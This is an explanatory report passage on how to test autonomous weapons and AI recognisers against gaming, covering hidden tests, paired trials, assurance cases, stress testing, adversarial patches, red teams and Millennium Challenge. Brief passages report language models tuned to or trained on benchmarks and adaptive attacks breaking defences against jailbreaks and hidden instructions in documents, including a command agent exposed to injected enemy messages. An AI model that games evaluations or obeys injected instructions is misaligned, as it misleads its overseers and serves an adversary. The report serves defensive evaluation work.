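A hidden test set, which the Pentagon already requires for image recognisers, addresses tuning and memorisation. Testers can also use one to estimate how much tuning has taken place. *How Much Do Large Language Model Cheat on Evaluation?* (2025) does this for language models by comparing their scores on public and private tests in the same subject. It proposes publishing the private tests afterwards and writing new ones about every six months.

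Suppose a munition's recogniser scored 95% on pictures the contractor had seen and 78% on hidden ones. The contractor may have tuned it to the first set, but the hidden pictures may also have been harder, as the new ImageNet pictures apparently were. To separate the two effects, testers could run a reference recogniser that nobody had tuned to either set. If its score fell by 12 points, tuning would have to explain only about five of the 17 points the munition's recogniser lost.

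Hidden test data can leak, so testers need a way to detect leaks. *AgentFairBench* (2026), a test of whether AI agents discriminate, includes a "canary" in both its public and private sections. A canary is a distinctive marker that should appear nowhere else, so a model that reproduces it has probably trained on the test. A recogniser cannot reproduce a marker, but testers could plant a few wrong labels, such as tractors labelled as tanks, and leave them out of the score. A recogniser that labels those tractors as tanks but gets similar tractors right has probably trained on the test's labels.

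The main cost is collecting realistic pictures that the contractor has never had. Contractors may also be as reluctant to hand over a valuable model as testers are to hand over the test. *Double Blind Evals* (2026) describes running both inside a hardware enclave, a protected part of a computer that encrypts its contents so that no one outside can read them. The tester therefore never sees the model and the contractor never sees the test, and the computing overhead is less than 5%. This would suit a recogniser or a language-model agent better than a live flight, where the contractor's staff can usually see what the target is.

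A hidden test can still reward the wrong skills. *The AI Evaluation Ecosystem* (2026) simulated developers competing on 13 benchmarks and found that private tests reduced the effect of gaming by amounts that varied widely, and increased it on three benchmarks. This happened because the private version rewarded a different mix of skills from the public one. A medical test, for instance, rewarded models that were good at general reasoning. Similarly, if a hidden test of tank recognition used only pictures from one high-quality camera, it might mostly reward a recogniser for handling sharp images.

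### Scenarios drawn after the design is frozen

A contractor can rehearse for a trial, just as it can for a set of pictures. If it knows that the munition will approach from the south at noon and look for three tanks beside a wood, it can make sure the munition succeeds in that scenario. Testers can prevent this by choosing the scenarios at random after the contractor has delivered the final software.

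*LLM Olympiad* (Cruz and Aji, 2026) proposes a full version of this procedure for language models, based on school olympiads. Organisers publish the rules in advance but seal the problems, and entrants submit their models before anyone outside the committee sees a problem. Organisers then run every model with the same software and release the problems afterwards. They also publish a hash of the sealed problems, which is a short code calculated from the file. Altering the file would change the code, so outsiders can check that nobody swapped a problem later.

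For the munition, testers could record a hash of the delivered software, then roll dice to choose the light, terrain, target type and camouflage for each scenario. The contractor may have tried hundreds of versions beforehand, but it has to choose one without seeing the official scenarios. If engineers fix a fault during the test, testers need to draw new scenarios for the new version.

Testing randomly drawn scenarios takes time, and a range cannot supply every condition on demand. A draw might call for fog in a dry month, for example. If testers may draw again whenever a scenario is inconvenient, difficult scenarios will tend to drop out of the test. It is better to remove conditions the range cannot supply from the list before the draw and record them as untested.

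Random draws can still miss rare conditions. A condition that makes up 1% of expected use has about a 75% chance of never appearing in 29 draws. Testers can deal with this by drawing a fixed number of scenarios from each category, such as six at night and four near civilian traffic, while keeping the details of each scenario random.

### A floor for each measure

A single weighted score lets a contractor offset a serious weakness with strength elsewhere. Suppose officials expect 80% of a munition's use to be in daylight and 20% at dusk. They divide each share equally between military and civilian vehicles and set a pass mark of 90%.

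| Vehicles labelled correctly | Weight | Score | Separate floor |
|---|---|---|---|
| Military, daylight | 40% | 98% | 90% |
| Civilian, daylight | 40% | 97% | 90% |
| Military, dusk | 10% | 94% | 90% |
| Civilian, dusk | 10% | 60% | 90% |
| Weighted total | 100% | 93.4% | none |

The recogniser passes on its total score, although it labels 40% of civilian vehicles as military at dusk. It would still pass if its score for civilian vehicles at dusk fell to 26%. It would fail if the test required at least 90% on each measure. Using the total also encourages the contractor to spend its money on daylight performance, because one more point in daylight raises the total as much as four at dusk.

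Organisations game measures whose weights are published. *Gaming and strategic opacity in incentive provision* (Ederer, Holden and Meyer, 2018) describes how American law schools responded to the *U.S. News* rankings, which use published weights. Some cut full-time enrolment to raise their median entry score, and some created jobs for their own graduates to improve their employment figures.

Floors require more testing, because each one needs its own trials. Under the zero-failure rule, showing 90% reliability at 95% confidence takes 29 trials for one measure and 116 for four. A recogniser that is right 99% of the time on every measure would then have only a 31% chance of passing all four. If testers run 61 trials on each measure and allow up to two failures on each, that chance rises to 91%, but the total rises to 244 trials. Adding floors does not increase the risk of passing a bad recogniser,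 because a recogniser that is inadequate on any measure must still pass the test for that measure.

A floor gives the contractor no reward for exceeding it. This reduces the pressure to over-optimise, which is partly why Manheim recommends limited targets, but a contractor may then stop at 91% when it could have reached 97%. Adding more measures does not help if the same trick works on all of them. Manheim gives the example of a school that adds tests in more subjects when its students are cheating. Similarly, if the contractor has photographed the range, floors for tanks, lorries and cars there are all equally easy to reach.

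### The worst score as well as the average

Minimum required scores apply only to the categories that officials thought to list. Reporting the lowest score across many conditions can reveal a weakness they did not expect. Averaging over expected use also treats conditions as if they arose by chance, but an enemy will look for those in which the munition does badly. If the munition succeeds 95% of the time in nine equally common conditions and 30% of the time in the tenth, its average is 88.5%. An enemy that learned of the weakness and could arrange the tenth condition would reduce the success rate to 30%.

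The lowest score across several test conditions exaggerates weakness because it partly reflects bad luck. If a munition is 95% reliable in every condition and testers run 50 trials in each of 20 conditions, the lowest of the 20 scores will average about 89% by chance alone. Testers should run new trials in the lowest-scoring condition before concluding that there is a problem.

Judging a weapon only on its worst score would also be a mistake. It would favour a munition that succeeds 82% of the time in all conditions over one that succeeds 80% of the time in heavy snow and 95% otherwise. A force that expects to fight in a desert would want the second, so it would need to see the average score as well as the worst.

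### Paired tests

A recogniser may score well in every condition by relying on a shortcut. To check for this, testers can change only the feature that should matter and keep the rest of the scene the same. For example, they could photograph a tank in a muddy field, then replace it with a tractor in the same place and take a second picture. A recogniser that had learned "mud means tank" would give the same answer both times, so it would get one of the two pictures wrong.

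The reverse test changes something that should not affect the result. Suppose testers photograph 100 vehicles first on mud and then on grass, and the recogniser correctly identifies 91 on mud and 81 on grass. If these were two unrelated sets of vehicles, chance alone would produce a difference at least that large about 4% of the time.

Pairing gives testers more information. Suppose the recogniser got 80 vehicles right on both surfaces and eight wrong on both. These 88 show no effect of the ground. Of the other 12, it got 11 right only on mud and one right only on grass. If the ground made no difference, a split at least that uneven would occur only about 0.6% of the time. This comparison is called McNemar's test, and *AgentFairBench* uses it with an analysis plan fixed before data collection.

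Paired tests are slow to stage, and small mistakes can spoil them. A tank that drives away leaves tracks, which the recogniser might use. Editing the tank out of a picture digitally is cheaper but may leave traces around the edges. Pairs also do not show how often the munition will succeed in a war, because testers chose them to isolate a cause, not to represent a battlefield.

Some tests have the advantage of checking the reason for an answer. Tate (2019), in *What Counts as Progress in the T&E of Autonomy?*, argues that testers should want the right behaviour for the right reasons, because the reasons carry over to situations nobody tested. Tate's example is a self-steering car system from Nvidia. An analysis of which parts of the image influenced its steering showed that it almost ignored the road surface and relied on features that marked the road's edges. That could be a good way to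 steer, but engineers would want to test it on a road with no clear edge.

### When gaming does not pay

All these measures make gaming harder, and testers can also make it less profitable. Suppose a contractor gains *g* if it games a test undetected. If testers catch it, which happens with probability *p*, it forfeits the gain and loses a further *L*, perhaps through a fine or exclusion from future contracts. Its expected profit from gaming is

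(1 − *p*)*g* − *pL*.

A developer can expect to lose by gaming a test when the chance of detection, *p*, is greater than *g*/(*g* + *L*), where *g* is the gain if the gaming goes undetected and *L* is the loss if it is caught. If the loss is four times the gain, this threshold is 20%. Testers can exceed it by combining modest checks, since two independent checks that each catch 12% of gaming will together catch about 23%.

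The penalty deters only if the contractor expects to pay it. If the contractor thinks the government would impose it in only half of detected cases, the threshold is much higher.

| Loss if caught | Detection needed if the penalty is certain | Detection needed if the government imposes it half the time |
|---|---|---|
| Equal to the gain | 50% | 67% |
| 4 times the gain | 20% | 33% |
| 9 times the gain | 10% | 18% |

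A government may well not carry out its threat, because it may have no other supplier or may need the munition for a war that has already started. A contract can set a fine of $400 million, but a company with $50 million in assets can lose only $50 million. If it could gain $100 million by gaming the test, only a detection probability above 67% would deter it. The people who decide whether to game the test may also have different interests from the company. A manager who collects a bonus this year and leaves next year may not care what testers discover in five years.

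False accusations also weaken deterrence because they expose honest contractors to the penalty. If testers wrongly accuse an honest contractor with probability *f*, that contractor has an expected loss of *fL*, and the detection rate needed to deter gaming rises to (*g* + *fL*)/(*g* + *L*). If the loss is four times the gain and testers falsely accuse 5% of honest contractors, they need to catch 24% of gaming instead of 20%.

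The calculation also assumes that someone decided to game the test. A fine does not deter a learning algorithm from exploiting a simulator fault. Engineers who have accidentally trained a system on test images may not know it, and a severe penalty gives them a reason not to check. A programme could reduce this problem by punishing contractors much more heavily for concealing such contamination than for contamination they find and report.

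### Secrecy or openness?

The idea that people prepare more evenly for a test they cannot predict is old. Ederer and colleagues trace it to Jeremy Bentham, who argued in 1830 that civil service candidates would have to study every part of a subject if they did not know which part the examiners would choose.

Ederer and colleagues examine a version in which the examiner hides the weights. In their model, an employer wants a worker to do two tasks, but only the worker knows which is easier. A worker who knows how much each task pays concentrates too much on the easier one, but a cautious worker puts effort into both if the employer chooses at random which task will earn more.

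In the case of the munition, a contractor might have ten months to improve the recogniser, with each month of work raising its score by two points in daylight or one point at dusk. The government will toss a coin after delivery and pay a bonus for the improvement in whichever condition comes up. If the contractor works only on daylight, it is paid for 20 points or none, an average of ten. If it divides its time so that both scores rise equally, it is certain to be paid for 6.7 points. A cautious contractor might prefer the certain payment, but a large company with many contracts might well gamble. Ederer and colleagues find that hiding the weights works only if the worker dislikes risk enough, and that the employer has to pay more to compensate for the risk.

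Keeping test conditions secret can reduce a contractor's effort to prepare. Lazear (2006), in *Speeding, Terrorism, and Teaching to the Test*, compares tests with police patrols and concludes that examiners should announce the exact requirements to people who find learning difficult. Suppose there are ten conditions and testers can check only two. Preparing for a condition costs the contractor $1 million, and failing in a tested condition costs it $4 million. If it does not know which two will be tested, the expected penalty for neglecting any one condition is $0.8 million, so it prepares for none. If the testers announce the two, it prepares for those. With a penalty of $10 million, secrecy works better, because the expected penalty rises to $2 million and the contractor prepares for all ten.

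The case for keeping test conditions secret is stronger when the test is used for certification. A test of two announced conditions might lead to a better munition than a secret test with weak penalties, but a pass would be evidence about only those two conditions.

The most serious objection to hidden tests is that outsiders cannot correct them. Cruz and Aji describe how researchers corrected a well-known set of school mathematics problems. Two language models, Claude 3.7 Sonnet and Llama 405B, had made the same number of errors on the original set, but Llama made eight times as many as Claude on the corrected one. The researchers could find the faults because the problems were public. In a secret set of military pictures, a tractor might stay mislabelled as a tank for years, and a contractor whose recogniser correctly called it a tractor would lose a point without learning why.

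Secrecy also gives whoever runs the test a great deal of power. *Benchmarking is Broken* (2025) points out that only the curator of a private benchmark controls access, updates and scoring. Manheim adds that secrets tend to leak as people work out what earns a reward, and that officials may be tempted to help participants if their own performance depends on the results.

Temporary secrecy, which Cruz and Aji propose, avoids many of these problems. Testers publish the rules, the types of conditions and the pass marks in advance, but release the specific scenarios only after the test is over. A weapons programme could not release everything to the public, because the results would show an enemy where the munition is weak, but it could release the material to the contractor and to outside reviewers with security clearance. The main disadvantage is that testers need new scenarios for every test.

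Developers still need feedback, and a separate practice set can supply most of it. After a failed official test, testers could also describe the failure, for example that the munition did badly at dusk near civilian traffic, but withhold the test pictures until those pictures are no longer used in tests. The description would help the contractor fit the next version to the test, but much less than the pictures would.

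### Assurance cases

Officials who receive separate results for floors, worst conditions and pairs still have to decide what the results show together. They can do this with an assurance case, a structured argument that links claims about a system to the evidence for them. Tate, who remarks that "a pile of evidence is not an argument", defines an assurance case as an argument that a system is dependable enough to field in a specific operational context.

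The case for a loitering munition might begin with the claim that it will attack only listed types of armoured vehicle when used by day over open desert. That claim depends on others. The recogniser must distinguish those vehicles from civilian ones, it must do so for vehicles and places that were not in its training pictures, and the munition must break off if it leaves the approved area. Each of these claims needs its own evidence. Even a score of 99% on the range where the contractor took the training pictures would not show that the recogniser works in unfamiliar places.

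Writing the argument out this way makes it easier to see when a score does not support the claim based on it. The Department of Defense guidebook also tells programmes to record "defeaters", reasons a claim might be false even though the evidence seems to support it. For example, the test pictures might show only clean vehicles, while a real enemy's would be covered in dust.

Some of the most important claims about an autonomous weapon concern what it will not do. Tate and Sparrow (2018), in *Acquisition Challenges of Autonomous Systems*, compare such a weapon with a rifle. A rifle's safety certificate covers whether it might explode in a soldier's face, but not whether the soldier might shoot a civilian, because armies deal with that risk by selecting and training soldiers. An autonomous weapon's design has to prevent it from shooting civilians. No test can prove that something will never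 happen, so the programme has to argue that even unidentified dangers are extremely unlikely to lead to a catastrophe. Tate and Sparrow say this argument must persuade people outside the programme office.

Assurance cases are slow to write and maintain, and the guidebook warns that it is hard to calculate how much confidence the whole case deserves. Suppose a case rests on five claims, and officials are 95% sure of each. If the doubts about them are independent, the chance that all five are true is about 77%. An official who looks at the claims one at a time could easily be too confident in the whole case.

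### Certifying one task at a time

Task-based certification covers only what testers have examined. The guidebook describes certifying a system for specific tasks, adding more as it matures, and withholding certificates for tasks where it has not proved trustworthy. A munition might be certified to attack armoured vehicles over open desert by day, but not in towns or at dusk. This makes some gaming less useful, because a contractor that tunes the munition to the desert gets it certified only for use there.

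Porter and colleagues recommend a gradual version, which they compare to the training of hospital doctors, for systems that are too dangerous to test live and too difficult to simulate well. The force trains the system in all its skills but first fields only the least risky one, under supervision, while the system records what it would have done with the others. The munition could start by finding vehicles and reporting them to an operator, while recording which ones it would have attacked. If those choices prove sound over many missions, officials can consider letting it do more.

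These records are valuable evidence because they come from real missions that no contractor could have rehearsed. But they usually show whether the munition's decisions matched those of the operator, who may also have been wrong. They also cannot show how an enemy would respond to the munition's attacks, because it made none.

Dividing certification into tasks creates new opportunities for gaming. A contractor can seek certificates for the easy tasks first and advertise that the munition has passed nine out of ten, even if the force bought it for the tenth. More tests also mean more chances to pass by luck. If each of 20 tasks has its own 29-trial test, a munition that is only 90% reliable at each task would earn about one certificate by chance. According to the guidebook, realistic scenarios are also expensive to develop, and judging complex decisions is partly subjective.

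### Can an assurance case be written to pass?

A programme has to produce an assurance case to win approval, so the case can be gamed like a test score. The best-documented military example is the Nimrod, a British reconnaissance aircraft. Its safety case, which is an assurance case about safety, stated that the aircraft was safe. On 2 September 2006, a Nimrod caught fire over Afghanistan after fuel leaked onto a hot pipe, and all 14 people aboard died.

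Charles Haddon-Cave, the British judge who led the official inquiry, recalls in *Zen and the Art of Safety Case Maintenance in the Post-Nimrod World* (2017) that the air force had left the whole safety case to the aircraft's original manufacturers, who charged several hundred thousand pounds. None of the people who flew or maintained the aircraft at its base took part, and few knew that the case existed. Officials signed it off during a PowerPoint presentation, although 40% of the risks, including the fatal one, were still open or not properly dealt with.

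This could happen without anyone inventing evidence. Haddon-Cave found that military safety cases generally started from the assumption that the equipment was safe, and that auditors checked whether people had followed the process, not whether the argument was sound. An earlier inquiry into a British rail crash at Ladbroke Grove had heard similar complaints, so the problem was not limited to one aircraft or to the armed forces.

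Haddon-Cave still considers safety cases invaluable when people use them properly. The inquiry recommended that the armed forces write their own, keep them short and give front-line crews a major part in the work. It also proposed renaming them "risk cases" so that authors would look for dangers instead of arguing that there were none. The government accepted 80 of the inquiry's 84 recommendations but rejected the new name, according to a presentation by Britain's Military Aviation Authority (MAA, 2014).

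A new name would probably have made little difference unless different people looked for the dangers. *Assessing confidence in frontier AI safety cases* (2025) describes writing a safety case as motivated reasoning, since the writers set out to reach a particular conclusion. It recommends a systematic search for defeaters, such as the possibility that evaluators under pressure may bias tasks. However, *A Taxonomy of Real-World Defeaters in Safety Assurance Cases* (2025) notes that this search takes a lot of work and is itself prone to confirmation bias. *Defeater Cards* (Gohar, Hunter and colleagues, 2026) adds that people describe defeaters inconsistently and that reviewers find them hard to check, and it proposes a standard record for each one.

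Standard records would help reviewers, but an office could fill them with objections it already knew how to answer. Reviewers would learn more from whether the search changed anything. The Department of Defense guidebook describes a safety analysis of an uncrewed aircraft controlled by a neural network. The aircraft had already been through the mandatory airworthiness and safety processes. Before it flew, a team of experts examined how its control system, including the handover between human and machine, could lead to an accident. They found 50 more safety-critical issues and made 49 changes to the flight-test procedures.

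## What can adversarial and red-team testing show?

The experts who found 50 more safety issues in the uncrewed aircraft were deliberately looking for ways it could fail. Random trials can show how often a weapon fails, but they will probably miss a rare failure. In an automated search, a program uses the results of earlier simulated runs to choose a next run that is more likely to end in failure. A red team is a group of people who act as an intelligent enemy and try to make the system fail. They can use methods that nobody thought to put in a simulator.

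Paul Scharre's book *Four Battlegrounds* (2023) describes a test in which DARPA engineers spent six days teaching a robot to detect people by having Marines walk around it. On the seventh day, eight Marines tried to touch the robot without being detected, and all succeeded. Two somersaulted for 300 metres, two hid under a cardboard box, and one moved behind branches stripped from a fir tree. More trials with walking Marines would not have revealed these failures. An automated search could have varied the Marines' speed and distance, but it would not have tried a cardboard box unless an engineer had thought to include one.

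### Searching for the likeliest failure

Adaptive stress testing is an automated search for the most probable way a system can fail. Lee, Mengshoel and colleagues (2018), in *Adaptive Stress Testing*, used it on a prototype of ACAS X, which tells airline pilots to climb or descend when another aircraft comes too close. ACAS X is not a weapon, but it is hard to test for similar reasons. Its failures are rare and depend on a long sequence of events.

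The method reverses the usual roles in reinforcement learning, so the learner controls the surroundings and the system under test responds. At each step of a simulated flight, the learner chooses the chance events, such as a turn by one of the pilots. The simulator then advances one step and returns the probability of those events and whether a failure has occurred. The learner tries thousands of sequences and gradually favours choices that earn a higher score. It needs no access to the system's internals, because *The Adaptive Stress Testing Formulation* (2020) treats the whole simulator as a black box.

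The score has three parts. The learner gets a large bonus for causing a failure. If the flight ends safely, the learner loses more points the farther apart the aircraft stayed. It also has the logarithm of the probability of each event it chose added to its score. Adding logarithms is equivalent to multiplying probabilities, so among the sequences that cause a failure, the most probable one scores highest.

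Suppose a munition misses if it meets a gust that has a 1 in 1,000 chance of occurring, or if three independent events, each with a 1 in 5 chance, happen together. The three events have a combined probability of 1 in 125, so the search should select that more likely route to failure. Without the probability term, it could just as easily return an unlikely failure, such as one caused by a hurricane.

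Lee and colleagues searched 100 encounters between two aircraft and found a near-collision in 18 of them. Random sampling with the same computing time found none. In one near-collision, the aircraft crossed in altitude during the five seconds a pilot took to react, so the pilot told to climb began from below the other aircraft. In encounters with three aircraft, the search exposed a flaw in how they coordinated their manoeuvres. The developers already knew about this flaw and were working to fix it.

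A variant of the method compares two systems and looks for cases where one fails and the other does not. Across 2,700 encounters, the search returned 28 flights in which ACAS X had a near-collision and the older system it was replacing did not. The reverse search returned 39 flights in which only the older system had a near-collision. Testers could use this technique on a munition with retrained software to look for targets that the approved version recognised and the new one misses.

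Like any other learning algorithm, a search can also exploit faults in the simulator. In some of the near-collisions, a pilot swerved suddenly towards the other aircraft. Real pilots are less likely to do that because they get early warnings, which the simulator left out. Testers therefore need to check each simulated failure before blaming the system for it.

### Mapping where success turns into failure

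The Range Adversarial Planning Tool, from the Johns Hopkins University Applied Physics Laboratory, helps test ranges decide which live trials to run. It looks for performance boundaries, where a small change in the scenario causes a large change in the result (Mullins, Stankiewicz and colleagues, 2017, *Delivering Test and Evaluation Tools for Autonomous Unmanned Vehicles to the Fleet*). Testers learn little from a live trial far from any boundary, because they can already predict the result.

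Finding a boundary is easy when only one variable changes. Suppose a munition recognises tanks up to some unknown distance between zero and 4,000 metres. Testers can try 2,000 metres, then 1,000 or 3,000 depending on the result, and keep halving the interval. Ten runs narrow the boundary to about four metres, whereas ten evenly spaced runs would only narrow it to a little more than 360 metres.

In the tool's main example, a simulated undersea vehicle has to cross an area two kilometres wide, reach a goal and get to a recovery point before its battery runs out. The tool can change six variables, which are the two coordinates of each of three obstacles in the area. Each run receives two scores, one for reaching the goal and one for returning safely.

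The tool first simulates some obstacle arrangements and fits a statistical model to predict the scores of untried ones. It then picks new arrangements where the model predicts a steep change in score or where there are few results nearby, and updates the model after each run. After the search, it groups the runs by outcome and pairs neighbouring runs from different groups. Engineers might receive two nearly identical arrangements, one where the vehicle hits an obstacle and another where it avoids the obstacle but goes home without reaching the goal. They can stage both on a range to find out why the vehicle behaved differently.

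On artificial problems with known boundaries, the search covered nearly the whole boundary with less than half as many runs as evenly spread sampling. But it needed far more runs with three variables than with two, which is discouraging for weapons with dozens of relevant variables.

Chance also makes the boundaries harder to find. In *Search-Based Testing Methods for Evaluating the Resilience of Autonomous Unmanned Underwater Vehicles*, Mullins, Stankiewicz and Huntley (2019) added ocean currents and navigation errors, so the same scenario could end differently each time. With enough randomness, the search did no better than evenly spread sampling. They got clearer boundaries by grouping runs by measurements such as the distance to the recovery point instead of by pass or fail. This distinguished changes in the vehicle's decisions from bad luck. The tests also showed that the vehicle planned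 its route without allowing for errors in its estimated position, a design fault that meant even small errors could take it into a prohibited area.

The tool's map of boundaries could also help someone game a test. A programme office that knows where its vehicle starts to fail can schedule official trials well within the conditions where it succeeds. Government testers should therefore have the same map and know what the engineers chose to vary.

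### Camouflage, decoys and adversarial patterns

An enemy can also change what a weapon's sensors detect by camouflaging targets, using decoys that imitate them, or applying adversarial patterns. These patterns are designed to make recognition software err, even on objects a person would identify easily.

Decoys are the oldest of these, and they can be very effective even if the enemy knows nothing about neural networks. Suppose a munition correctly labels 95% of tanks and mistakes 80% of decoys for tanks. If the enemy has ten tanks and sets out 30 decoys, the munition will label about 9.5 tanks and 24 decoys as tanks, so only about 28% of the objects it would attack are real tanks. The enemy has lowered the munition's precision by changing the mix of objects in the area, without hiding any tanks.

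Most research on adversarial patterns has used digital tests, in which researchers edit a picture before giving it to the recogniser. In 2019, Simen Thys and colleagues edited pictures of people to add a patch calculated to fool a detector. The detector then found only about 26% of the people it had found in the original pictures, compared with 87% when the patch was random noise. In 2020, researchers at TNO, a Dutch research organisation, reported that a patch covering only a small part of a parked aircraft could hide the whole aircraft from a detector in aerial images.

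In physical tests, a camera photographs an adversarial pattern from varying angles and distances and in changing light, which usually weakens the pattern's effect. Kevin Eykholt and colleagues reported in 2018 that stickers on a stop sign made a classifier misread it in every picture taken in controlled conditions and in about 85% of video frames from a moving car. Those conditions were fairly favorable to the attacker because the sign was flat, close and facing the camera.

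Detectors are harder to fool in conditions closer to those of aerial surveillance. In 2022, Gavin Hartnett and colleagues at RAND, an American research organisation, put printed patches in a desert and photographed them from above. They found it far more difficult to fool the detectors than earlier work had suggested, and concluded that the real-world threat may be overstated. One likely reason is that aerial images have too little resolution to capture a detailed pattern. If each pixel covers 30 centimetres of ground, a panel three metres across fills only about 100 pixels.

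This justifies discounting the most dramatic digital results, but it would be a mistake to certify a munition as resistant because a few printed patterns failed. A munition that dives at its target gets a closer view of the pattern as it approaches, and an enemy can improve a design after watching it fail.

### Why fixed attacks flatter a defence

A defence that works against a fixed list of attacks can be very weak against an attacker who studies it. Suppose each pattern has a 10% chance of fooling a protected recogniser. Testers who try random patterns will report that the defence works 90% of the time. An enemy with a captured munition can try 30 patterns in a workshop before using any in battle. If the results are independent, the chance that at least one works is 1 − 0.9³⁰, or about 96%. The enemy loses only a little time on each pattern that fails, and can use one that works on every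 tank it has.

A defence that withstands standard attacks can still fail against an adaptive attack, which is designed for that particular defence. In 2018, Anish Athalye, Nicholas Carlini and David Wagner examined nine recently published defences for image recognisers. Seven of them disrupted the information that standard attacks use to find a recogniser's mistakes, but left many of the mistakes in place. Adaptive attacks defeated six of the seven completely and the other partly. In 2020, Florian Tramèr and colleagues defeated 13 more defences. Most of the inventors of these defences had tried to test them against adaptive attacks, but inventors find it hard to attack their own work with enough determination.

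The same thing has happened with language models. In October 2025, Milad Nasr and colleagues tested 12 defences meant to stop people from making models break their rules or follow instructions hidden in documents. Most of the defences had originally been reported to stop almost all attacks. Adaptive attacks succeeded more than 90% of the time against most of them, and people in a contest with over 500 participants broke every defence they faced. A command agent that reads intercepted messages could be exposed to hidden instructions, since an enemy can write the messages.

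In these studies the attackers often knew exactly how the defence worked, and a real enemy may not. Secrecy can therefore delay successful attacks, particularly on a weapon that the enemy has not yet captured. But testers should assume that the enemy will eventually obtain any munition used in large numbers. American rules already call for tests against adaptive adversaries.

### GARD and SABER

DARPA has run two programmes on these problems. It announced the first, Guaranteeing AI Robustness Against Deception (GARD), saying that existing defences protected only against specific attacks defined in advance (DARPA, 2019). GARD produced a testbed called Armory, in which researchers can run their defences against known attacks and alter the scenarios (DARPA, 2021).

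Armory makes it easy to reject a bad defence and lets different groups repeat the same experiment. However, surviving every known attack shows only that a defence is worth a serious attempt to break it. DefenseScoop's *DARPA transitions new technology to shield military AI systems from trickery* (2024) reported that DARPA had passed technology from GARD to the Pentagon's Chief Digital and Artificial Intelligence Office that year. The handover shows that the office wanted the tools, but not how much harder they make it to fool a fielded weapon.

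The second programme, Securing Artificial Intelligence for Battlefield Effective Robustness (SABER), is building a red team to attack complete systems in realistic conditions. According to DARPA's *SABER*, researchers have mostly tested such attacks in simulations or controlled physical settings, and the risks to AI on the battlefield "remain largely unknown". The red team is meant to assess autonomous ground vehicles and aircraft that could enter service within one to three years.

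SABER's plan begins with four months of preparation, followed by four exercises over nine months, according to AFCEA, a military communications association. The exercises are supposed to establish baseline measures for attackers and defenders, and include repeated tests on unmanned ground vehicles. Military & Aerospace Electronics reported in February that DARPA gave BAE Systems a $3.9 million contract for the programme (*BAE Systems to help defend military artificial intelligence (AI) from data poisoning*, 2026). No exercise results appear to be public yet.

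Two details of the design are promising. DARPA's *Securing Artificial Intelligence for Battlefield Effective Robustness (SABER) Frequently Asked Questions (FAQ)* (2025) states that the red team must consider several sensors. The ground vehicle has cameras and a laser scanner, and the drone has ordinary and thermal cameras. DARPA will also give the red team different amounts of information about the systems to see how much access matters. If a weapon resists attackers who know nothing about it but fails against those who have its software, officials will know how much they are relying on secrecy.

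### Millennium Challenge 2002

The best-known dispute over a restricted red team concerns Millennium Challenge, an American war game held in July and August 2002. It cost $250 million and combined computer simulations with live manoeuvres by some of its 13,500 participants. The game was set in 2007 and was meant to test new ideas about fighting quickly with superior information. Paul Van Riper, a retired Marine general, commanded the red force, which represented a regional power in the Gulf. According to Zenko (2015), in *Millennium Challenge*, General William Kernan, the commander of US Joint Forces Command, had promised "free play" beforehand and said the red force could win.

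Van Riper expected the American "blue" force to attack, so his red force struck first, with missiles and explosive-laden speedboats. Zenko reports that 19 ships sank, including an aircraft carrier. Kernan had the simulated ships refloated because troops were waiting to practise a landing. The controllers then told the red force to put its air defences in the open and forbade it to shoot at incoming transport aircraft. Van Riper gave up command six days into the exercise.

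In *Opposition Force Senior Mentor's Observations of Millennium Challenge 2002* (2002, National Security Archive), Van Riper lists the restrictions and judges how each affected the assessment. One version of the rules let blue ground forces, but not red ones, start a fight at night. The controllers refused to let the red force use chemical weapons, and had its troops surrender two islands so that the blue force would have only two others to attack. From 29 July, the exercise director gave orders directly to Van Riper's chief of staff. Van Riper concluded that the blue force no longer faced a thinking enemy who could win, so results after that date were of little use for judging the new ideas.

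Kernan replied in a September briefing, *Gen. Kernan And Maj. Gen. Cash Discuss Millennium Challenge's Lessons Learned* (2002), that Van Riper had judged an experiment as if it were an exercise. In a real war, commanders would have waited for chemical contamination to clear or landed elsewhere, but the experiment had the transport aircraft for only 36 hours, which left no time for either. Kernan denied that anyone had fixed the outcome in advance and regretted using the words "free play".

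Kernan also had a reasonable objection to the sinking of the fleet. The live ships had to use peacetime training lanes close to shore, and the simulation moved the virtual ships to match them. Real ships would normally have stayed well out to sea. The organisers had also switched off some of the ships' simulated defences because they were firing at civilian traffic. Van Riper's report answers part of this objection. Some of the blue force's missiles could not shoot down air-launched missiles in the simulation, but when a retired naval officer removed every hit by an air-launched missile, the losses fell by only one ship. That correction does not account for the ships' position, so the 19 sinkings are poor evidence of how a real fleet would have fared.

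The organisers had a good reason to refloat the ships, since sending thousands of troops home after the first battle would have been wasteful. But they could have recorded the red force's victory as the result of the experiment and run the landing separately as training. In its final report, the command later admitted that the organisers had constrained the red force until "the end state was scripted", which guaranteed a blue victory. A summary of the same report, in a copy at the Hoover Institution, describes the event as the command's most extensive and realistic assessment of its ideas yet. An official who read only the summary could easily have missed that the outcome was scripted.

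The red force's attack was still useful to some of the people it defeated. Zenko reports that the blue commander, General B. B. Bell, called the experience a "eureka" moment and later set up at least 20 red teams.

### What a search can't establish

A search is designed to find failures, so the share of searches that succeed is not the system's failure rate. Lee and colleagues found near-collisions in 18% of the encounters they searched. When other researchers drew about six million encounters at random from the same traffic model, a later prototype had near-collisions in about 1.7 of every 10,000. The prototypes differed, but most of the roughly thousandfold gap arises because the search deliberately chose unfavorable chance events.

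Weighting conditions by how often they occur can sometimes correct for a deliberately difficult test. Suppose a munition fails in 40% of flights with strong gusts and never otherwise. If half the simulated flights are gusty, it fails in 20% of them, but if only 1% of real flights are gusty, it would fail in 0.4% of those. This correction works for weather because gusts have a natural frequency. When an enemy can exploit a weakness at will, it is more useful to know how much effort it took to find the weakness.

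Finding no failures may also mean very little. Lee and colleagues point out that when their search found no near-collision, either none was possible from that starting position or the search had missed it. Similarly, a red team that finds no weakness may have missed one, so the value of its result depends on how likely it was to find a weakness if one existed.

Suppose half of all munition designs have a serious weakness, and a red team has a 20% chance of finding it in each week of work.

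| Weeks of work | Chance of finding the weakness if it exists | Chance that a munition has it if the team finds nothing |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 20% | 44% |
| 2 | 36% | 39% |
| 5 | 67% | 25% |
| 10 | 89% | 10% |

A report that a red team "found no serious weaknesses" could apply to any row in the table, so officials need to know how long the team worked, how skilled it was, and what information and equipment it had.

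Testers can estimate a red team's ability by planting weaknesses. If they secretly add ten to a test version and the team finds seven, it may find roughly 70% of similar real ones. They can also estimate how many weaknesses remain by having two teams search separately. Suppose one team finds 12 and the other finds 10, with six in common. The second team found half of the first team's 12, which suggests that its 10 are about half of the total, or about 20. The teams found 16 between them, so about four remain. Both estimates are probably optimistic, because planted weaknesses tend to be easier to find and teams with similar training tend to overlook the same things.

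### Ways to weaken a red team

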